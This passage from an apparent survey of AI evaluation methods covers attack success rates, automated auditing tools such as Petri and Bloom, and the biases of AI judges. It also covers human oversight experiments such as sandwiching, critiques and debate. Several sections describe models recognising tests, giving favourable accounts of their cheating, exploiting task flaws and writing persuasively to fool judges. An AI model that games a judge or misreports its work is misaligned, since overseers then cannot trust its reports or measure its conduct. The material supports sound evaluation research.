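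In one published comparison, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had 392 chances to get a harmful answer to each request, while the older one was judged on a single answer. A request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries. The new method may still be better, but the two percentages don't show that it is.

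They also tested repetition by itself. They asked an older model, Llama 2 7B, the same unaltered questions 50 times each, and for 83% of the questions the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little. Anyone who claims that a sophisticated attack works should first show that it beats simple repetition.

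The requests may not measure what the researchers intend. The same earlier study used 160 supposedly harmful questions, including one about how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable rule. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten questions from the study's category of forbidden political activity and judged that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such questions may just mean that the model is helpful.

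Even when the questions and budgets match, the judge can create a difference between two systems' measured rates of harmful answers. Suppose each system gives harmful answers to half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. For system A, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. For system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. B looks considerably more dangerous, although the systems are equally safe. Evaluators can correct for this only if they measure the judge's errors separately for each system.

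Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time. With an AI judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing on the same kinds of request, and the judge's errors do not favour one side. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers state which kinds of harmful request they care about, what counts as success and what the attacker can do. They found that published studies often define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they share. Readers usually cannot fix this later, because recalculating a result with a different budget requires very detailed records. Their objection does not apply to red-teaming that only aims to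 find examples, since one genuine failure is informative however many attempts it took.

### Estimating how often failures occur

Suppose a company's coding agent carries out 100,000 tasks a month. An AI search picks 400 of them because they look likely to go wrong, reruns the agent on each and finds misconduct in 12, or 3%. If the agent would behave properly in all the other tasks, the rate of misconduct in ordinary use is 12 in 100,000, or 0.012%. If it would misbehave in one in 1,000 of the others, the rate is about 0.11%, about nine times as high. The search provides no evidence about which rate is right, because it didn't cover the other 99,600 tasks.

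Most of the 12 cases could be versions of the same flaw if the search found one failure and then tried similar tasks. The search was still useful, because it found a flaw that the company should fix.

To estimate the ordinary rate, the evaluators need to pick tasks at random from ordinary use. A random sample of 400 would probably be too small, because if the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 67% chance that the sample will contain no misconduct. As a rule of thumb, when a random sample of *n* cases contains no failures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For 400 tasks that limit is 0.75%, and it would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure to bring it down to 0.1%.

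The search can still let evaluators make the estimate with fewer tests. Suppose it marks 2,000 of the 100,000 tasks as promising, and the evaluators test a random 400 of those. If 12 show misconduct, there are probably about 60 cases among the 2,000. The evaluators also test a random 4,000 of the other 98,000 tasks and find two cases, which suggests about 49 more. The total is about 109 cases in 100,000, or 0.11%. Without the second sample, the estimate would have missed nearly half the cases.

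That estimate is still rough. With only two cases, the true number among the unmarked tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to about 180. False alarms also matter a lot when real cases are this rare. A judge that wrongly flagged one proper task in 1,000 would add about 100 false cases to the 109, so people would have to check everything it flagged.

The calculation works because the evaluators know how many tasks are in each group. They don't have these numbers when an AI model invents the situations, as in Petri and Bloom. A Bloom result of 3% means the behaviour appeared in 3% of the scenarios that Bloom generated with those settings. Real records are a better basis for claims about ordinary use, but using them may raise privacy problems, and past tasks may not resemble future ones.

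### Attacker access and realism

As in other tests, a red team's access should match the threat the claim covers. It should test a claim about customers on the finished product, and a claim about people who steal the model on a version with the safeguards off. The number of attempts should match too, so a red team standing in for customers should get as many as a customer could make before the company closed the account.

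Petri's auditor can rewrite the tested system's instructions, control the results of its tools and rewind the conversation. A business that builds a product on the model can do some of this, but an ordinary customer of that product cannot. A failure that Petri finds is evidence about the model, but it doesn't show that a customer could cause the same failure. A red team that finds nothing through a chat window provides very little evidence about what someone with fuller access could do, and overlooking this is worse for safety than overestimating what a customer could do. Bloom doesn't rewind conversations, so they are somewhat closer to ordinary use.

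When a test looks for misconduct that nobody is trying to provoke, it matters whether the situation could plausibly arise and whether the tested system treats it as real. Anthropic found many clues in Petri's transcripts that could reveal that it was a test. In one scenario, messages were dated 2024, which a more recently trained model might recognise as too old. The auditor also imitated human users unconvincingly. It used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats, and asked almost six times as many questions per message.

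A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic thinks this made some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, such as the one for self-preservation, slightly too low. In one of Bloom's tests of the same model, Gupta and colleagues removed the transcripts that a judge had rated as unrealistic, invalid or showing awareness of the test, and the measured rate of misconduct rose slightly. The remaining transcripts may differ from the removed ones in other ways, though, and a judge can detect awareness only if the model gives some sign of it.

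Artificial scenarios can also make a model behave worse than usual. In Petri's whistleblowing experiments, some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents explicitly called this harmless. The scenario resembled a scandal, with messages about keeping the matter quiet, and the models may have been acting out the role it seemed to call for. An unrealistic test therefore does not reliably give an upper or lower limit on misconduct. In its risk report, METR put little weight on benchmarks of models' tendencies or on artificial demonstrations, and relied more on incidents from companies and its own tests.

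Developers of these tools have tried to make the scenarios more convincing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make tests harder to recognise. The version documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* has a filter that can reject unrealistic messages from the auditor, but it is off by default. Two evaluators who both report using Petri may therefore have run rather different tests.

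Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor system instructions, tool definitions and code from actual deployments. In tests of whether models exploit flaws in their tasks, the average "realism win rate", which measures how well transcripts pass for real ones, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models exploited flaws did not change significantly. This is limited reassurance that the earlier, less realistic tests had not badly distorted that behaviour. Most of the improved transcripts still did not pass for real ones, and a model that can recognise both versions as tests might behave the same way in each.

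## Experiments on AI judges

Automated red-teaming produces far more transcripts than people can read, so an AI judge usually decides which count as failures. If the judge is often wrong, the measured failure rate will be wrong too. Evaluators can measure a judge's errors, and sometimes correct for them, but only if people have labelled some of the same transcripts.

### Building and checking a judge

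A judge is usually an ordinary AI model with a long prompt. To search for cheating, CAISI wrote a rubric listing the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with an "other" category for anything new. The prompt also included the original grader's score. Three different models reviewed each transcript, and CAISI reported a detection when their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10.

CAISI deliberately started with "overzealous" reviewers, telling them, for instance, to flag every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. The aim was to miss fewer cases by accepting more false alarms, as with a lower threshold in automated red-teaming. Staff read the flagged cases, tightened the rubric and saved their own verdicts to test later versions against. They also studied cases where the reviewers disagreed, to find rules that needed clarifying.

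Reviewers were more reliable when they were given the intended solution. Hacking puzzles hide their flags in many different ways, so reviewers without the solution often mistook a proper method for a shortcut. An answer key is legitimate help for a judge, though not for the tested system, because the evaluation doesn't measure the judge's ability to find the solution. The judge must still be told that other honest solutions may exist, or it will mistake an original solution for cheating.

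Sharing answer keys with judges is risky because a key that anyone can download may end up in a model's training data or appear in its web search results. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers could release solutions only on request.

To find out how good a judge is, people label a sample of the same material and compare their labels with the judge's. A judge can flag a clean case (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean cases that it passes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and expert reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar ones (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%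 specificity). The researchers then used it on 65,704 pairs.

The percentage of cases on which a judge and people agree is much less informative. If 4% of transcripts contain cheating, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 96% of the time. People also disagree with each other, so some of a judge's apparent errors may be errors in the human labels. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two researchers chose the better of two answers, or called a tie, for 400 pairs, and agreed on only 266.

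### Judges that mark their own answers

Evaluators often worry that a model will favour its own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and one by another model or a person. All three models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change how well they recognised their own writing, the strength of the preference changed roughly in proportion. The researchers took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, but accepted that a correlation could not prove it.

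The order of the summaries also affected the models' choices. When the researchers swapped the two, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. The researchers therefore asked in both orders and averaged the results.

A model may prefer its own answers because it is biased towards them or because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate the two explanations. It found that much of capable models' self-preference was legitimate. Stronger models were more biased towards their own answers when those answers were wrong, but they were wrong less often.

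Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that even this overstates the bias. A model that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, and may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and had the judge choose again. If a judge picks its own bad answer 40% of the time and another model's bad answer 37% of the time, only the difference of three percentage points is self-preference. When they reran four earlier studies with this control, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared.

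One of the four was the 2024 summary experiment. On one set of articles, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary 49.2% of the time but chose other models' inferior summaries about 18 percentage points more often, which is the opposite of self-preference. The comparison used only 59 summaries, though, and GPT-5 decided which ones were inferior, so it is weaker evidence than the results on questions with known answers.

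Roughly half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant bias, and some of the effects were large. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that most reported self-preference may come from measurement flaws, while the cause of the rest is still contested.

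Even before the dispute is settled, evaluators can easily use a different model as the judge and hide who wrote each answer. In one of the 2024 experiments, Panickssery and colleagues got GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to reverse their preference just by swapping the authorship labels.

### Judges that mark similar models

Using a different model helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges on answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers gave the model's true accuracy and showed how much its mistakes overlapped with the judge's, after allowing for chance. The judges marked the free-text answers without an answer key.

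Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, since good models tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

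A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. When the researchers used one model's answers as the key, models weaker than that one scored too high and stronger ones scored too low. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so a more accurate judge will not necessarily solve the problem.

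An answer key should remove much of this effect, because the judge no longer needs to know the answer. But many tasks, such as giving advice or writing an essay, have no key. Awuni and colleagues studied this kind of task with four families of openly available models, which judged each other's answers but never their own. Qwen's answers were better than the other families', and this was the main reason the Qwen judge looked strongly biased when measured by how much it favoured its own family over the others.

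The researchers therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Judges supported answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than the other judges did. This gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, and it did not shrink when the researchers took human verdicts on quality into account. The text was also more predictable to same-family judges, which statistically accounted for about 61% of the effect.

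This result doesn't show whether a judge favours familiar writing or misses the same errors as related models, but either would distort a ranking. The 6.7-point effect is larger than the gap between most neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that relies on an AI judge. The four model families are fairly old, so the effect may be larger or smaller for current models.

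### Why nine judges can be worth two

CAISI averaged several reviewers partly to smooth out each one's occasional mistakes, which works well when the mistakes are random. If three judges each miss 20% of cheating cases and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of them. But if the judges all miss the same cases, they still miss 20%, and their agreement gives the evaluators false confidence.

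Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. The judges had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. He estimated the number of independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

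All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong about 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

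This result is weaker evidence against panels than it may seem, because evaluators may not know in advance which judge is best. Kohli cites earlier work in which panels did better than the average judge. He also deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so a "wrong" verdict sometimes meant agreeing with a large minority. But a similar pattern appears on exam-style questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a vote did not always identify the right answer.

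Evaluators can therefore use a panel to reduce noise, but should not treat a unanimous verdict as confirmation. Having a person check a sample of those verdicts will probably help more than adding a tenth model.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

If evaluators know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true rate from the rate it reports. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The formula is also useful in medical screening, where a test's mistakes can distort the measured rate of a rare disease.

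The observed rate is the share of all transcripts that the judge flags, and the true rate is the share that really contain the behaviour. The judge flags some transcripts correctly and others by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the real cases that the judge catches, and the second is the clean transcripts that it wrongly flags. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

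observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge flags 8% of transcripts, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimated true rate of cheating is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. At that rate, 400 of 10,000 transcripts would contain cheating. The judge would catch 320 of those and wrongly flag 480 of the 9,600 clean ones, making 800 flags in total, or 8%. The true rate is half the observed one, and three in five flags are false alarms.

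The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the estimate would drop from 4% to about 1.4%. Evaluators looking for rare behaviour therefore need many labelled clean transcripts as well as examples of known cheating. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 200 labelled clean transcripts would leave the 4% estimate uncertain by about four percentage points either way, even with a good supply of labelled cheating. With 1,000, the uncertainty would be about two points.

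The formula can also give impossible results. If this judge flagged only 3% of transcripts, the estimated rate would be negative, because false alarms alone should have produced 5%. Researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero, but it may mean the measured specificity doesn't apply to the new transcripts.

If a judge misses most faults, a clean report from it is only weak evidence that the agent works properly. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that handle transactions and found that the judge caught only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. Suppose five of 100 conversations are faulty, and a judge has a one in five chance of catching each faulty one and raises no false alarms. The chance that it flags nothing is still about 33%.

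### When error rates differ between models

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new transcripts as on the labelled ones. The formula allows for a change in the true rate of cheating, but the assumption may fail if one model's transcripts are harder for the judge to read than another's.

Suppose models A and B both cheat in 4% of runs. The judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B, perhaps because B makes more harmless web searches that look suspicious. The judge flags 8% of A's runs and 12.8% of B's. If the evaluators measure the judge's error rates on A and use them for both models, the formula gives 4% for A and 10.4% for B. The correction widens the false gap from 4.8 points to 6.4 because it divides the difference in flag rates by 0.75. With a worse judge, the divisor is smaller, so the false gap grows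 more.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this on a set of biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it was 12.7 points behind in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large. When Fiedler corrected both scores with one shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, and the 95% interval excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge was barely better than guessing at marking Gemma's answers but considerably better at marking Qwen's.

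Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method starts from human labels of each model's own answers and relies on the judge only as far as it agrees with those labels. This method picked the right winner but put the lead at about 15 points, three times the true figure, because the judge was too inaccurate for any formula to correct.

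### Systems that write for the judge

A tested system can itself cause such a difference in error rates, because much of what the judge reads is the system's own writing. The system might describe a failed repair as a success, explain why a forbidden action was allowed, or address instructions to whoever reads the transcript. In AISI's tests of cheating, models often gave this kind of favourable account when asked what they had done.

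This can happen without any intention to deceive. If developers reward a model for high scores from a judge, training will reinforce whatever the judge overrates. It might reward long answers, a confident tone or tidy formatting, whether or not the work is any better.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) provides some evidence that AI judges and people respond to different things when they rate a model's behaviour. The judges' ratings tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm did not explain the match. The judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the answers' actual length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Using several judges or changing the order of the answers does not remove a bias that all the judges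 share.

Evaluators could easily mistake a persuasive system for a well-behaved one. Suppose a new model cheats in 4% of runs, but its explanations are so persuasive that the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The judge then flags 6.4% of runs, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated cheating rate of 1.9%, about half the true rate.

Evaluators can make a judge harder to manipulate by showing it the system's actions and their results as well as the closing summary. They can also tell the judge to treat everything in the transcript as evidence and not to follow any instructions in it. Keeping one judge out of training helps too, because the model has no chance to learn that judge's particular weaknesses. If the training judge's scores rise while the reserved judge's scores and human ratings stay flat, the model has probably learned to exploit the training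 judge's weaknesses. Similar judges may share those weaknesses, so the comparison with human ratings matters more.

### Conditions for relying on a judge

Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, who study how to evaluate AI agents, point out that the tools for inspecting agents' records are "not foolproof" and need evaluation too. How thoroughly to evaluate an AI judge depends on its job.

A judge that only chooses transcripts for people to read can be fairly inaccurate, as long as it rarely misses real cases. False alarms waste time but never reach the published result. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts the judge did not flag. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, suppose they confirm 320 of the 800 flagged cases and find nine more in a random 1,000 of the other 9,200. That suggests that the judge missed about 83 cases and that the true rate is about 4%. This estimate does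 not assume that the judge's old error rates still apply.

If the judge's verdicts go directly into a published rate, the evaluators need human labels for the same tested system on the same kind of task. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their uncertainty, and saying whether the published score is raw or corrected. For a comparison between models, the evaluators should measure both of the judge's error rates for each model. If the judge is poor, he advises them to make a weaker claim rather than choose the correction that gives the most favourable answer.

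The judge also needs some independence from the tested system. A model analysing the records of its own incident is the least independent judge, because it is likely to have all the same blind spots as the tested system. A judge from another developer is better, but the experiments on shared errors give little reason to assume that it is independent.

Meeting these conditions may save less human work than evaluators hope. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it marks. This is a serious limit for tests of the newest models, because there may be no stronger model to judge them. Giving the judge an answer key may avoid the limit, because a judge can often recognise a correct solution it could not have found.

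## Experiments on human reviewers helped by AI

Evaluators check AI judges against human labels, but people can label work reliably only if they understand it. A reviewer may not be able to tell whether a long program is secure or a legal argument is sound. AI help can make up for this, but the helper is often the tested system or a similar model. It may miss the faults the reviewer is looking for, or make a wrong answer sound convincing. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors.

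### Sandwiching

Researchers can tell whether AI help made reviewers more accurate only if someone knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called "sandwiching" that meets this requirement. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then use the model to do the task as well as they can, without help from the experts, who only score the results at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, except that experts can check their work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same design and measures a method by how far results under non-expert supervision fall short of results under expert supervision.

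In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Instead of experts, they used two multiple-choice tests with known answers. MMLU consists of exam questions, many on specialist subjects. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants could question an AI assistant in any way they liked.

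| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With a model's help, people closed about 55% of the gap between their unaided score and the experts' on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. But these results come from only four people per test. The researchers dropped a fifth person from each group for doing far better than the others without help. This was reasonable, because the design requires people who know less than the model, but it made cases where the model was no use harder to see. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. On MMLU, the group's combined vote was right only 81% of the time even at the highest confidence the scale allowed.

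Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the assistant had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. This may be partly because people asked more about harder questions. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the assistant's.

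That strategy can produce impressive results without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 65% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person copies the model's answers to the other 60%, they score 79%. If the model already knows everything the person knows, the same strategy scores only 65%. Its advantage over the model alone would therefore shrink as models learn more, which is when people would need it.

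To test this, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, subjects in which few of them would know anything the model did not. Each person answered four two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, still below the model's 75%. The 2022 result therefore did not hold in this setting, although the participants did learn something from the model.

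### Written critiques

An AI model can also help by writing a critique, which points out possible faults and leaves the person to decide whether they are real. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. The critiques also exposed flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead.

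OpenAI later applied the method to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained partly on programs into which people had inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

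Models often struggle to find what is wrong with a subtly incorrect program even when they can write a correct one themselves, according to a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues that Recchia and colleagues cite. An AI critic may therefore be weakest at finding the faults that people most need help with.

The other limit is that directing a reviewer's attention can fail to help. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so both groups would have scored slightly higher by accepting every answer.

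The list may have failed because it was poor. Experts judged only about 40% of its points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The result is weak evidence that good critiques don't help, but it shows that a model can't be relied on to identify where its own answer needs checking. A separate group of ten people did the same research without any AI and also scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, although in such a small group this may reflect those two people more than the effect of the help.

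### Debate

In a debate, two copies of an AI model argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one. If so, the method would work even when the judge could not have found the answer alone.

Early tests gave mixed results. Short debates about QuALITY stories did not help judges who had little time to read the stories. Khan and colleagues got much better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read the story and quote from it, while the judges could not read it. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The figures for AI judges were 76% and 48%.

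Part of that gain came from hiding the story from the judge, since any faithful quotation then gave the judge new information. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran debates with weaker AI models as judges and no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which no text was hidden from the participants. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was true half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

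This supports the claim that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put the 95% interval for the final 57.6% at roughly 47% to 68%. The judges may therefore have ended up no more accurate than guessing. For the same reason, the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. AI judges in the same study gained little in most settings, and some did worse.

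The single adviser is also a weak baseline, because an adviser who has to defend the false answer half the time is much less useful than one who gives the answer it believes. As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with an advanced model giving its honest view. Carro and colleagues do not fill this gap, because they assigned the adviser a side. Recchia and colleagues' first study contains a hint that opposing arguments could help. Half of the participants read a short argument for each answer before they talked to the model. They were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

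Evaluators can get more accurate answers from debates by combining judges' votes. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate with each other (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Confidence also helped predict accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

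It is less clear how well debate works on stronger systems. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared it with three other oversight games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in ability. But every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Over-reliance

People over-rely on AI help when they accept help that they should have rejected. Recchia and colleagues found that online research can make this worse. After 20 minutes of it, people had become more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the part of the study that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and the researchers suspect that people took each one they confirmed as support for the conclusion.

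A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The second result is worrying for oversight, which is most needed when the AI is better than the people. But most of the experiments used older systems, and the review found no clear effect either way in the studies from 2022–23.

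The way the AI presents its help can make a large difference. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, May 2026) describes an experiment on reporting illegal social media posts. The 450 participants had to find the illegal posts in a simulated feed and pick the German law that each one broke. One group worked alone. A second got conventional help, in which the AI highlighted one law and explained why it applied. For a third, the AI set out arguments for and against several laws without choosing one. In both groups with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

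When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of the people who saw arguments for and against picked the right law, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single suggestion. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so these percentages give odds of about 2.8 and 0.85, a ratio of about 3.3. Sekwenz and colleagues also report a much larger odds ratio of 10.96 (95% interval 4.35 to 27.65), which comes from a statistical model and applies to near misses, where the AI favoured a plausible but incorrect law. The advantage of seeing arguments for and against was much smaller when the AI favoured an irrelevant law, probably because people noticed that mistake anyway.

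The balanced help had drawbacks. When the AI was right, 82.0% of those using it picked the right law, compared with 86.7% of those who got a single suggestion. That difference may be due to chance, but a real loss is also possible. If this loss and the gain when the AI was wrong are both real, the balanced help is better overall only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. People using it also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision compared with 204, and it did not improve the reasons they wrote for their reports.

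The experiment probably shows fairly well how balanced help works when the AI is biased, because the arguments for the wrong law were deliberately stronger than those for the others. It is less informative about evaluators, who have more expertise and time than the public. The 74% and 46% figures compare two kinds of AI help, so they do not show whether people would have done better without AI help.

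Reviewers can also rely on the AI too little. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people who were supposed to oversee an AI that graded student tests mostly started grading the tests themselves. Redoing the work is a sound check when there is little of it and people can do it, but it saves no time, and it is impossible when the work is too hard for them. Some participants later proposed focusing on cases where they expected the AI to do poorly, such as unusual answers and tests with zero or full marks.

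### What each kind of help lets the reviewer check

These experiments differ in what they leave for the person to verify:

| Help | What the reviewer can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether it agrees with what they already know | Most of the grounds for it |
| Critique | Whether each reported fault is real | Faults the critic did not report |
| Evidence | Whether quotations and sources are genuine and relevant | Evidence the AI left out |
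| Debate | Whether each side answers the other's points | Mistakes that both sides share |

A verdict from the AI is the fastest kind of help, but it gives the reviewer the least to check. Adding an explanation helps only if the reviewer can verify its steps, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may do harm.

Critiques work best when faults are much easier to confirm than to find. If a critic says that a program crashes on an empty file, the reviewer can run it on one. CAISI's transcript reviewers apply the same principle when they cite the numbers of messages that look suspicious. But if a critique reports no faults, the reviewer has nothing to confirm. Like a clean report from an AI judge, such a critique is weak evidence that there are no faults if the critic often misses real ones.

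Evidence is easier to check if it comes from a source the AI does not control. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants asked the assistant for quotations and then looked for them in the story. This would expose an invented quotation, but not a genuine one that a later passage contradicts. Debate is meant to solve that problem, because the opposing debater has a reason to quote the later passage. It fails if neither debater finds the passage, which is more likely when both are copies of the same model. It can also fail if the judge cannot follow the argument.

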